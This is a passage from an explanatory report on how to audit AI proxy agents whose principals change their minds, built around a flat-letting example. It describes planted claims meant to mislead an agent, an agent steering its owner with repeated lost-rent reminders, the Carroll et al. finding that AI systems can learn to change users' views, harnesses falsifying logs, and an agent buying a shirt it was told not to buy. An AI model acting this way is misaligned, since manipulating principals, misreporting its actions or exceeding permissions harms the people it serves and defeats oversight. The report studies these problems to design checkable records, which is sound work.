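Li and colleagues do not correct these figures for response noise. If nobody's preferences had changed, but each rating had an independent 13% chance of jumping three points or more because people answer inconsistently, about 17.5% of events would still have met the definition. Noise that large may be unlikely on a seven-point scale, but the study had no quick retest to rule it out. The plans that fell through offer a partial check, because participants rated the related preferences for those too. If these ratings jumped as often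 as the others, the events probably didn't cause the jumps. The paper leaves cancelled and delayed plans out of its main estimate and reports no figures for them, but anyone can now run the comparison on the released data.

The sample also limits how well the 17.5% figure applies to landlords. All but one or two participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They had picked preferences they expected the event to affect, so the rate for preferences in general is probably lower. In a dispute, the figure is at best a rough base rate to start from.

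Participants also forecast their own ratings for every later survey. According to the appendix, this allows a test of projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If people have this bias, their forecasts should vary less from survey to survey than their later ratings. A week after the last survey, participants reported how much they thought their preferences had changed. The paper gives no results for either measure. The reports of perceived change would be especially useful here, because comparing them with the recorded change would nearly repeat the 2008 study of false memories, with everyday preferences and over weeks instead of a year.

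From the third survey on, participants could explain any rating that differed from their own forecast by two points or more. If the owner's June answer differs from her March one, the agent should likewise ask her why in June, while she is more likely to remember.

### Whether AI agents notice

Li and colleagues used the human data to build a test for AI models. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences. In one example, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct frameworks. The model reads the history, which averages about 4,300 turns, and must choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies matches the old preference.

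The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the 4,245 questions right. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history. All 25 did worse when the preference had changed, by 2.7 percentage points on average. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, and every model was above the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

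These differences are smaller than they may sound. The models averaged only 27.9% accuracy when nothing had changed, so most of their mistakes had some other cause. The share of wrong answers that matched the old preference also varied with the AI model that wrote the conversations: 38.2% for OpenAI's o3, 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the questions. The drop in accuracy was similar for all three. So there is fairly good evidence that models do worse after a change, and weaker evidence that they generally fall back on the old preference.

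A follow-up with two newer models is more useful for designing a log. On 200 questions, the researchers removed everything from the history except the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, no better than with the full history, so finding the right messages was not their main difficulty. The researchers then added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference. Astra's score rose by 22 points and Argon's by 11. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox, added in the same place, did not raise Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points, so some of Argon's gain may have had little to do with the sentence's content.

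People can often work out the new preference from the old one and the user's messages about the event. Given both, a majority of three annotators chose the intended answer on 86.7% of 60 questions. All three chose it on only 70%, so the event sometimes left the new preference unclear.

The owner's agent can ask for the missing sentence. When the owner mentions her sister, the agent could reply, "Does this change anything about the tenants I can accept?" The question doesn't mention dogs, so it is unlikely to lead her, and her answer becomes a dated entry in the log.

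Searching the messages later is a poor substitute for logging updates as they happen. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. Keyword search can miss a relevant message that doesn't use the question's words. For example, a message about a sister moving in might help answer a question about a dog without containing the word "dog".

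The agent should also keep the original messages, not only its own notes. When Astra and Argon wrote notes on the relevant conversations and answered from those, their scores fell to 21.5% and 42.0%, even though they were told to record any changed preference and the reason for it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from testing agents on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel for 56 simulated users, whose preferences appeared, lapsed or changed between tasks. When the agents used their own notes instead of the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score fell from 45.6% to 42.7%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 33.1% to 37.8%. Notes may therefore help some agents do their work, but somebody judging a dispute still needs the original messages, because the agent may have left out the one that matters.

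### Real changes and planted claims

A letting agent also reads applicants' letters, references and web pages, and any of these could contain a false claim about what the owner wants. Hossain and colleagues point out that a sentence contradicting an earlier preference might be a real change of mind, a wish that applies only in one setting, sarcasm, or planted text. An agent may be unable to tell which from the sentence alone.

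If the agent believed whatever it heard last, it would believe planted claims too. Believing only what arrives in the owner's own messages would make it ignore a genuine change that her sister passes on, and it would still be fooled if the owner pasted part of an applicant's letter into an email without checking it.

Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that considers only where a claim came from and how long ago anything last confirmed the old preference. Let a be the share of planted claims the rule accepts, and r the share of genuine changes it rejects. Against an attacker who imitates genuine changes as well as possible,

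a + r ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the total variation distance, which measures how much genuine and planted claims differ in the evidence the rule uses. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If the rule accepts a share g of genuine changes, then r = 1 − g, so a + r = 1 − (g − a). By definition, δ is the largest value that g − a can take, so a + r is at least 1 − δ.

For example, suppose the rule looks only at the source. The owner's own messages contain 70% of genuine changes and also 40% of planted claims, because she pastes those in. Then δ is 0.3. An agent that trusts only her own messages accepts 40% of planted claims and rejects 30% of genuine changes. These error rates add up to 70%, and no other rule based on source alone can have a lower total.

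A rule that uses the whole history can do better than one based only on the source, because it can consider whether the owner had wavered before or had mentioned a reason to change. A test on simulated users matched each of 480 genuine changes to a similar planted claim. A source-only rule accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. These error rates add up to about 66%, almost exactly the estimated minimum for such a rule. For a classifier that read the whole history, tested on a held-out fifth of the pairs, the sum was about 33%. These figures apply to one set of attacks, and a better imitator would make the task harder.

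### When to ask

The limit doesn't apply to an agent that asks the owner, because her answer is new information. Let e be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, κ the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, and ε the chance that the answer misleads it. Hossain and colleagues show that asking is worthwhile when

κ + ε < e.

Suppose interrupting the owner is a twentieth as bad as making a mistake (κ = 0.05), and one in nine of her answers isn't her usual one (ε ≈ 0.11). Then κ + ε is about 0.16. If the agent is 70% sure that she meant what she wrote about animals, e is 0.30, which is above 0.16, so it should ask her. If it is 90% sure, e is 0.10, which is below 0.16, so it should go ahead.

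The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful and assumes that nobody can tamper with the answer and that the agent will follow it. An agent that weighs the answer together with what it already knew can benefit from asking in more cases. The formula also leaves out the answer's value as a record in a dispute. A question may be worth asking on 8 June even if the agent is fairly sure of the answer, because in September nobody will have to guess what the principal would have said.

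CAPTURE asks when it is too uncertain about which of the six responses fits, at most about once in twelve interactions. The researchers compared it with simpler systems on 480 simulated episodes.

| System | Genuine changes followed | Planted claims that affected a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Trusts only the user's own messages | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Same training as CAPTURE, simpler memory | 82.1% | 15.9% |
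| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

Most of CAPTURE's advantage over the simple rules seems to come from training on labelled examples, since the system with a simpler memory did nearly as well. Its security advantage disappeared when attackers could study a copy of CAPTURE and adapt their wording to it. In that test, 24.7% of planted claims succeeded, compared with 22.1% for the rule that trusts only the user's messages, a difference within the margin of error.

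The researchers then replayed the conversations of 40 real people, with planted claims added. The success rates were 12% for CAPTURE and 15% for the source rule, with widely overlapping intervals. Most of the genuine changes that CAPTURE missed were ones users had hinted at but not stated, much as in HorizonBench. About a fifth of the successful attacks repeated a small shift over many turns, which looks a lot like a person gradually changing their mind.

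No filter of this kind is reliable enough to settle a dispute, so the log should record where each claim came from so a person can check it later. If the owner pastes something into a message, the agent should mark which words she wrote.

### When the agent causes the change

A principal's change of mind can be genuine and clearly dated, and still be caused by the agent. Suppose that between 10 April and 3 June the agent sends the owner six messages about the rent she is losing. On 5 June she replies, "Fine, take a dog, even a big one," and on 9 June the agent accepts a thirty-kilo dog. The log shows that she changed her mind before the agent acted and that it followed her new instruction. But she might never have given that instruction without the six messages.

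*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an AI system can learn to change a person's views without anybody intending it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate this at −100 at first, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises his total ratings will convert him. If only his final opinion counts, a single round is enough to make converting him worthwhile.

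An owner's return statement is a final opinion in this sense, so an agent scored on it may learn to win approval. A company could instead score its agents against the owners' March answers, but an agent would then lose points for following a real change of mind in May. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system whose user's preferences can change, and find that each one either can reward the system for unwanted influence on the user or makes it too cautious.

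One definition of influence compares how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe how a single owner's preferences would have developed without the system, but a company with many owners can estimate this for a group. It could send 100 owners, chosen at random, a plain monthly statement and another 100 the agent's usual messages. If 15% of the first group and 30% of the second relax their rules on pets, the usual messages probably caused about half of the changes in the second group. This wouldn't prove that the messages changed any particular owner's mind.

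For a single owner, the best available evidence of a message's effect is her answers just before and just after it. If she wanted only small dogs on 1 June, received the message on 3 June and accepted any dog on 5 June, the message is a likely cause of the change. Something else in between, such as a letter from her bank, may have changed her mind, so the agent should also ask for her reason without suggesting one.

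Some influence is welcome, as when an owner accepts dogs after learning the relevant fact that a third of enquiries come from people with pets. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing influence only when the person would prefer the result to the system's doing nothing, under every set of preferences they might come to have. They acknowledge that this can be so strict that doing nothing is the only option left. A looser test for the flat is whether the owner would have wanted the message both in March and in September. She probably would have wanted an accurate count of enquiries, but not a sixth reminder about lost rent that left out the applicants without pets.

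The agent should log every message it sends the principal, including routine ones, because six reminders can add up to pressure even if none is objectionable alone. The log should include the exact wording of each message and any relevant facts the agent knew but didn't mention.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | 3 June, 18:05: "Another £900 lost this month. A bigger dog would solve this" |
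| Purpose | To get permission for a larger dog |
| Earlier messages on the subject | Five since 10 April, all saved |
| Known but not mentioned | Two enquiries from people without pets, both for July |
| Answer before | 1 June: small dogs only |
| Answer after | 5 June: "Fine, take a dog, even a big one" |
| Her reason | "You keep telling me how much I'm losing" |
| Asked by someone else | 8 June, by her solicitor, who mentioned the two enquiries: small dogs only |

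She went back to her March condition as soon as somebody else asked her and supplied the missing fact. The agent should not rely on her 5 June message to accept the thirty-kilo dog. If it does, and cites that message in September, the log contains enough evidence for anyone to challenge it.

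## Making the record checkable by an outsider

The log of the six reminders is evidence against the agent, but the agent's own software wrote it. Before the owner's solicitor asks for a copy, the company that runs the agent could delete the two enquiries from people without pets, or add a phone call in which the owner asked for a bigger dog. The solicitor wasn't there and needs a way to check whether the log has been changed.

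A log can fail in four ways. Someone other than the agent may have written it (a failure of authenticity), someone may have changed it since (integrity), something may be missing from it (completeness), or it may describe things that never happened (truth). A log can be authentic, unaltered and complete but still false. The agent could have written "Owner agreed to a large dog by phone, 2 June" that day, left the entry unchanged and kept a log with no gaps, even if no such call took place.

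### Sealing a forecast

In forecast 14, the agent gave an 80% chance that the owner would accept the eight-kilo dog on 9 June and a 65% chance that she would approve in September. The solicitor will ask her then, so it is better if the solicitor doesn't know what the agent expects. The agent can seal the forecast with a common hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, a small change produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that produces the same string.

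The agent sends the solicitor the forecast's hash on 9 June and the forecast itself in September. The solicitor then hashes the forecast and compares the two hashes. If they match, the agent hasn't changed the forecast since 9 June.

But the solicitor could work out the forecast in June by trial and error. If both probabilities are whole percentages, there are only 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. To prevent this, the agent puts a long random number, called a salt, in front of the forecast before hashing the two together:

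commitment = SHA-256(salt, forecast).

A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try.

The salt also gives the agent a way to cheat. If the agent forecast 0.8 and the owner says no, that forecast gets a worse Brier score than a missing one, which the solicitor treats as 0.5, so the agent gains by claiming to have lost the salt. The solicitor should give any forecast whose salt is missing the worst score, 1, or have a third person keep the salts.

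A hash chain protects a whole log, because each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format for AI agents, gives the formula as

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1)))).

JCS is a standard way of writing out a record so that spacing and field order can't affect the hash, and "hex" writes the hash as 64 characters. If the company changes 0.8 to 0.6 in entry 14, the hash in entry 15 no longer matches. The company can make the chain consistent again by recalculating entry 15 and everything after it, but it can't do this undetected once somebody else holds a later hash. If the solicitor has the hash of entry 20, any change to the first twenty entries will show, but the company can still rewrite later entries or drop them from the end.

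An outside timestamp helps show when a record was made. The agent sends a hash of its forecast to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. If that time is 8:41 on 9 June, the forecast existed by then, before the owner gave her answer in September.

It is harder to show that the forecast also came before the agent accepted the tenant, because the time of acceptance may come from the agent's own log. B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, points out that matching records show two parties agree about what happened, but not which event came first. If the letting website recorded the acceptance at 9:04 by its own clock, the two times together show the order. B also suggests making the action depend on the earlier record. The solicitor's system could issue a random code when it receives a forecast, and the website could refuse to complete a letting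 without one. Each code would have to expire and work only once, or an old forecast could cover any number of later lettings.

| Tool | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Authenticity: someone with the agent's key signed the forecast | Whether the agent or an employee used the key |
| Salted hash, held by the solicitor | Integrity of this forecast, and secrecy until September | Who wrote it |
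| Hash chain | Integrity and order of the entries, up to the last hash an outsider holds | Entries that the agent never wrote, or that someone cut from the end |
| Outside timestamp | That the forecast existed by 8:41 on 9 June | When the agent accepted the tenant |

None of these tools secures completeness or truth.

### A valid seal on a false log

*HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed, using AI agents that fix computer code, that a log's hash chain can verify even when the log is false. A program called a harness passes messages to and from the AI model, runs its tools and writes the log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the logs after the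 harness wrote them.

The researchers also had an AI model audit the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the software on which developers build and run agents. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software can only add to, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen keep no such log. A second model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the other, but the human annotators' sample did not include this property, so the finding still needs a human check.

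Logs can also omit events when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. A letting agent with the same fault might try to accept three tenants at once, and its log would show only the later acceptance of one.

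To test whether a careful reader would notice a false log, Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs, such as removing an entry or turning a failed test into a passed one. Three AI models and a panel of people then read altered and clean logs and judged which had been altered.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
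| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini catches 85% of false logs, but it also flags many clean ones, which makes its warnings less useful. If 100 of 1,000 logs were false, Gemini would flag 85 of them and 378 of the clean ones, so only 18% of its warnings would be right. Sonnet would flag 49 false logs and 45 clean ones, so about half of its warnings would be right.

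The researchers reworked their alterations until a strong AI model could not pick out the altered copy when shown both side by side, so clumsier forgeries should be easier to spot. Omissions are hard to spot either way. When asked directly whether logs were faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest logs.

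The models were much better at working out what had been wrong with the code, which they did in 74% to 91% of runs. But when they had to quote the passages they relied on and label which of them rested on more than the agent's own words, the share they labelled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. Someone judging the dispute over the dog could likewise reach the right answer from the agent's log and still overestimate how much evidence supports it.

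### A second writer

To check the log, an outsider needs to compare it with an account of the same events kept by a second writer, a party outside the proxy's control. Dai and colleagues built a second writer for their agents. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file the harness changed. They then compared this ledger with the harness's log. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions from the log, and entries found only in the log had been invented or rewritten.

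In the most convincing test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs and ran the check on one log at a time. It reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. It did report missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped them. In an earlier test, the check reported 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. That number fell to one only after they looked at those logs and added more exceptions. The comparison therefore needs some tuning for each log format before anyone relies on it. The tasks were also all coding jobs of at most seven minutes, which are very different from a five-month letting.

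Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert false entries that the check would miss. The check caught all 65 attempts with new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, because it tested only whether the sentence had ever passed through the ledger. In the flat example, the agent could copy the owner's real "Yes, that's fine" about a tenant with a bicycle and put it under a question about a dog. The researchers stopped such attempts by letting each genuine sentence count only once, though the stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs in one format.

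The letting website, the owner's bank and her email provider already keep records that can be compared with the agent's log. If the log lists five messages about lost rent and her inbox contains six, the log is incomplete. If the log lists a call on 2 June and her phone company carried none, the entry is false. The supplier of the AI model may also keep records. Dai and colleagues retrieved one supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and all were identical to the copies in their ledger. The supplier's copies are useful because whoever keeps the ledger could alter it.

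A second writer can record only what passes through it. If the agent phones applicants from a number that nobody else records, comparing the accounts will reveal nothing about those calls. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose *HANSARD*, an untested design for investigating groups of AI agents. Recorders outside the agents' reach number every event on each channel, so a missing number reveals a deletion. They acknowledge that an event on an unmonitored channel gets no number. If the agent does the numbering, the record has a similar weakness, because the agent can leave an event out before numbering it.

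Two accounts can also match and still be wrong. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had a harness turn a failed test into a passed one before either the model or the log received the result, so the false result also entered the ledger of messages. A separate record of the code the test program returned on finishing exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If an applicant's letter gives the weight of a thirty-kilo dog as eight kilos, the agent's log, the website and the owner's inbox may all contain the same wrong number. A vet's bill would be better evidence than any of them. A planted claim about the owner's wishes can spread through all the accounts in the same way. A second copy of the agent's reasoning also doesn't turn a provenance record into a fidelity record.

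### Refuting a claim and supporting one

In September the company might claim that its agent always asked before offering the flat to anyone with a large dog. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies a rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how to reach a verdict from them. For the flat, the claim might look like this.

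| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Entry on pets, 14 March: the agent must ask before accepting a dog of 10 kilos or more |
| Actions and period | Every offer the agent made between 1 April and 1 September |
| Records and writers | Agent's log (the agent); offers (the letting website); the owner's permissions (the solicitor, who receives a copy of each) |
| Verdict | Contradicted if any such offer had no permission; supported if the website's list is complete and every offer followed the rule; otherwise undecidable |

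One exception is enough to contradict the claim. If the website shows an offer to someone with a thirty-kilo dog, and the solicitor's complete file contains no permission for it, the claim is false even if other records are missing. But if the solicitor lost a week of email in June, the permission may have been in it, and the right verdict on that offer is "undecidable".

A verdict of "supported" requires more, as Zhao proves under a simple model. Suppose the agent's log contains two offers, both within the rule. In one possible history, those were the only offers. In another, the agent also offered the flat to the owner of the thirty-kilo dog and left this out of its log. The log is the same in both, so for someone who reads only the log, "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A method that relies on the log alone and never gives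 a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable". Signing and chaining the log doesn't help, because the third offer was never entered. A record outside the agent's control can distinguish the two histories if every offer has to pass through it.

Zhao's model assumes that an agent may leave out an action but never records one it didn't take. The invented sentences in the tests by Dai and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. An agent could log a question to the owner that it never sent, so someone should check its logged questions against the owner's inbox, as well as its offers against the website. Zhao's case, about a firm's email agent, uses constructed records, and nobody has tested the method on a real dispute.

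### What an approval proves

In that case, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. Its written policy is stricter. A person must first approve a permission on a separate server, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment. One email has a confirmation in the agent's own chat window but no permission on the server. Sending it therefore broke the policy, and the claim is false.

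The chat window is part of the agent's software, so the confirmation shows only that the software recorded a confirmation under that person's account. Zhao quotes a September 2026 draft standard on AI agent identity, according to which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Zhao does not conclude that the person never meant to send the email.

The letting agent's app could likewise log "Owner tapped Approve, 8 June, 21:14" when the owner tapped nothing, or when her screen mentioned a dog but not its weight. It would be better for her to approve on the letting website under her own login, with a record that names the tenant, the rent and the thirty-kilo dog. One approval can cover several applicants if it lists them all, which also saves her from tapping "Approve" fifty times and perhaps learning to do it without reading.

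No log can show what she understood, any more than a signed consent form can. She may have been half asleep, or have thought that a "medium" dog would be about the size of a spaniel. Zhao makes the same point about Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, and a log of confirmations isn't evidence that they can do either.

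### A permission is not a task

Even a genuine permission may not cover a particular task. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The shop has an order from the customer's account, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

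The purchase went through because the customer had given the agent access to the account weeks earlier. The shop could check that permission, but it couldn't see the instruction not to buy, which stayed with the agent's provider. The same problem arises with the flat if the owner authorised the agent to sign leases on the letting website but gave her conditions about dogs only to the agent.

Luitel proposes turning each task into limits that other companies can check. The provider would keep the customer's original words and show the customer the limits before the agent starts. It would then sign the limits and attach a reference number to every step of the task. The shop would check the limits before taking the order. Keeping the original words helps detect misreadings. If the owner wrote "small dog" and the agent sent the website a limit of 20 kilos, anyone could compare the two later.

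Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, does part of this for purchases. According to Luitel, it creates records of the limits the user approved and the information each participant received. It doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the records, or how a customer can get them.

The problem gets worse when agents delegate to other agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks their agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. Without linked records, the traveller can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

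### Laws and standards in progress

Few rules yet require anyone to keep such records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Zhao reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. An agent that rents out a single flat may not count as high-risk. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and it doesn't require anyone other than the system's operator to write them.

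As of September 2026, the international standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao, who reports their status, had not been able to read either, so he leaves open whether they would let an outsider check a log.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has several relevant drafts, though anyone can submit a draft and none is binding. Sharif's is dated 19 August 2026 but still gives August 2026 as the starting date for Article 12, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. Its technical advice is more useful. Sharif recommends that a separate component write the log whenever an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity, and would require high-risk systems to log entries both before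 and after any payment or message.

B's draft would also make systems sign and keep a record of every refusal. A log of all the letting agent's decisions would show that it turned away two applicants who had no pets, which its log of acceptances can't. B would require an entry at the start of any waiting period too. If the agent logs on 8 June that it is waiting for the owner's answer, nobody has to guess later whether it was waiting or had forgotten to ask.

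Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records, with an auditing service independent of all three. For important actions, a public log would hold proof that the record existed. They concede that the scheme would fail if a service refused to keep records or if all the parties colluded. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on setting up a working group for such standards, but the IETF declined on 6 July.

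In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. Luitel reports that the bill would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do if they have documented, limited and revocable authority to act for a user. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop ways of verifying that authority. It would not expressly require records that link up across companies, which the shirt buyer lacks. NIST's project on agent identity starts with agents that work inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for later.

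### Privacy, retention and keys

A complete log of a letting contains applicants' incomes, details of the owner's mortgage and the dates when her flat is empty. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend putting only a hash in any public log, keeping the content elsewhere, and encrypting sensitive parts so that only a named auditor can read them. Even then, anyone can still see from the public log that something happened and when.

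Sharif's format goes further and bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit log, recording hashes instead. This protects privacy only if nobody can guess the content. Someone could guess "dog: yes" from its hash as easily as an unsalted forecast, so short answers need salts, which the draft does not mention. A hash also can't help judge a dispute unless someone has kept the text, because it can only confirm that a copy of the agent's reasoning is genuine.

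If an applicant asks the company to erase their data, Sharif would delete the content of the entry and keep its original hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. The company could misuse this to get rid of an awkward entry, so the solicitor should see the applicant's request before the company deletes anything.

According to Sardianos and colleagues, Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which they consider short compared with how long lawsuits take. Six months would be short for the flat too, because the company would delete the owner's 14 March answer on 14 September, two weeks after her return. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes for years and content for less time. But for a dispute, the content has to last at least until the deadline for complaints has passed, and the company should suspend all deletion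 once a complaint arrives.

Before the agent starts work, they would also have the company seal a list of the records it will keep. If the list includes recordings of phone calls and the company can't produce any in September, somebody has lost or deleted them. Without the list, the company could say that it had never recorded calls.

A signature shows only that someone used a particular key. If the letting company holds the key that signs the owner's approvals, it can approve anything in her name. She should keep that key herself, for example on her phone, and the agent and the second writer should each have a different one. Somebody outside the company should keep a backup of the key that decrypts the log, because nobody could read the log if that key were lost.

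### A minimum arrangement

A household can do most of this by email, without cryptography, if it trusts someone to hold plain copies, but a firm with thousands of lettings needs to automate the process.

| Need | Household | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Second writer | A solicitor or friend with no stake, copied on every offer, refusal and question; the letting website's own history | A gateway that every offer must pass, run by another company or at least another team |
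| Preferences and forecasts | The owner emails her answers to the solicitor before leaving; the agent emails numbered forecasts before it acts | Salted hashes in a chain, with the latest hash sent to an outside timestamping service every day |
| Approvals | A reply from the owner's own account that names the tenant, the animal and the rent | A signed permission with the same details, from a server the agent can't write to |
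| Comparison | Agent's log against the website and her inbox, in both directions, on her return | The same, every day, with each mismatch kept on file |
| Retention | Until a date she and the company agree before she leaves, or until any dispute ends | Content until the time for complaints has run out; hashes for years |
| Keys and passwords | The agent can't send or delete email from the account she uses for approvals | Separate keys for the agent, the gateway and the owner; a backup outside the firm |

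The friend should be someone who doesn't care how the dispute ends, which rules out the sister with the allergy. If the household does only one of these things, it should copy every message to the friend when it is sent, because the copies will then have dates and the agent can't take them back.

The firm should also test its arrangement before a customer complains. It can delete some entries from a copy of its log, add a few false ones, and give the copy to whoever runs the comparison. If the comparison doesn't catch the false entries, then finding no discrepancies in a real complaint is little evidence that the log is accurate.

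## Deciding what the instruction meant when it was given

Even when both sides accept a log as genuine and complete, they can disagree about what its words mean. Suppose the owner and the letting company agree that on 14 March she said she could live with a small dog. In this version of the case, nobody read the entry back to her, so it doesn't give a weight limit. She was thinking of a dog under 10 kilos, but the agent thought she meant one under 20. On 9 June the agent accepted a tenant with a 15-kilo dog. In September the owner says the agent broke her instruction, and the company says the agent followed it.

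Contract and agency law have rules for such disputes. These mainly decide who bears a loss, so they are better for assigning blame than for judging whether the proxy read the instruction correctly. A court could hold that "small" covered the dog even though the owner had never wanted one that size. But to apply the rules, the court has to find out what each side meant in March and what each knew about the other, which anyone trying to identify a misreading also needs to know.

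The rules don't fit an AI agent exactly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that legal agency begins when the agent agrees to act under the principal's control, and software doesn't agree to anything. The company that runs the software could take on the role, but companies seldom do for consumers. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that expressly accepted duties of loyalty, care or obedience. He adds that a firm that builds a specialised agent on one of these models can promise more in its own terms. We assume here that the letting company has done so. If it hadn't, someone judging the dispute could still use the reasoning behind the rules, but couldn't apply them as law.

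### Fixing the date

The owner's words mean what they meant on 14 March, even if she bought a chihuahua in July and now thinks of a spaniel as a large dog. Hoffman cites *Bruce v. Blalock*, a 1962 South Carolina case in which the court asked what the parties would have said about the disputed phrase when they made their contract. An adjudicator can ask the owner the same kind of question: "If the agent had asked you on 14 March whether 15 kilos was small, what would you have answered?" Her answer will still rely on memory, but it will address what the instruction meant when she gave it.

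The agent's authority depends on a later date, the day it acted. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, when it acts, that the principal wants it to act that way. So on 9 June the agent had to read the March entry together with everything the owner had told it since. If she wrote "no dogs at all" on 20 May, it no longer matters what "small" meant in March.

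A message like that takes effect once the agent has notice of it, and notice includes what the agent has reason to know, so an unopened message in its inbox would probably count. Under the entry on pets in the earlier example, a revocation takes effect only when the agent acknowledges it. That term is bad for the owner because it rewards the agent for reading its messages late.

### Two meanings of the same word

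The best-known case about a misunderstanding is *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, from 1864. The buyers agreed to take 125 bales of cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship, and refused the cotton the seller shipped on the December one. The court found for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the two sides had never agreed on a ship, so there was no contract to enforce.

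In most misunderstandings, though, one side was in a better position to notice. In the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, section 20 covers whether there is a contract in such cases, and section 201 covers whose meaning prevails if there is. The same tests would apply to the flat as follows.

| What the two sides knew on 14 March | Meaning that prevails |
|---|---|
| Both meant under 10 kilos | Under 10, whatever other people call small |
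| The agent knew she meant under 10; she didn't know that it meant anything else | Hers |
| The agent had reason to know she meant under 10; she had no reason to know that it meant anything else | Hers |
| She had reason to know the agent meant under 20, because the company's guide said so; it had no reason to know that she meant less | The agent's |
| Neither had reason to know what the other meant, or both did | Neither |

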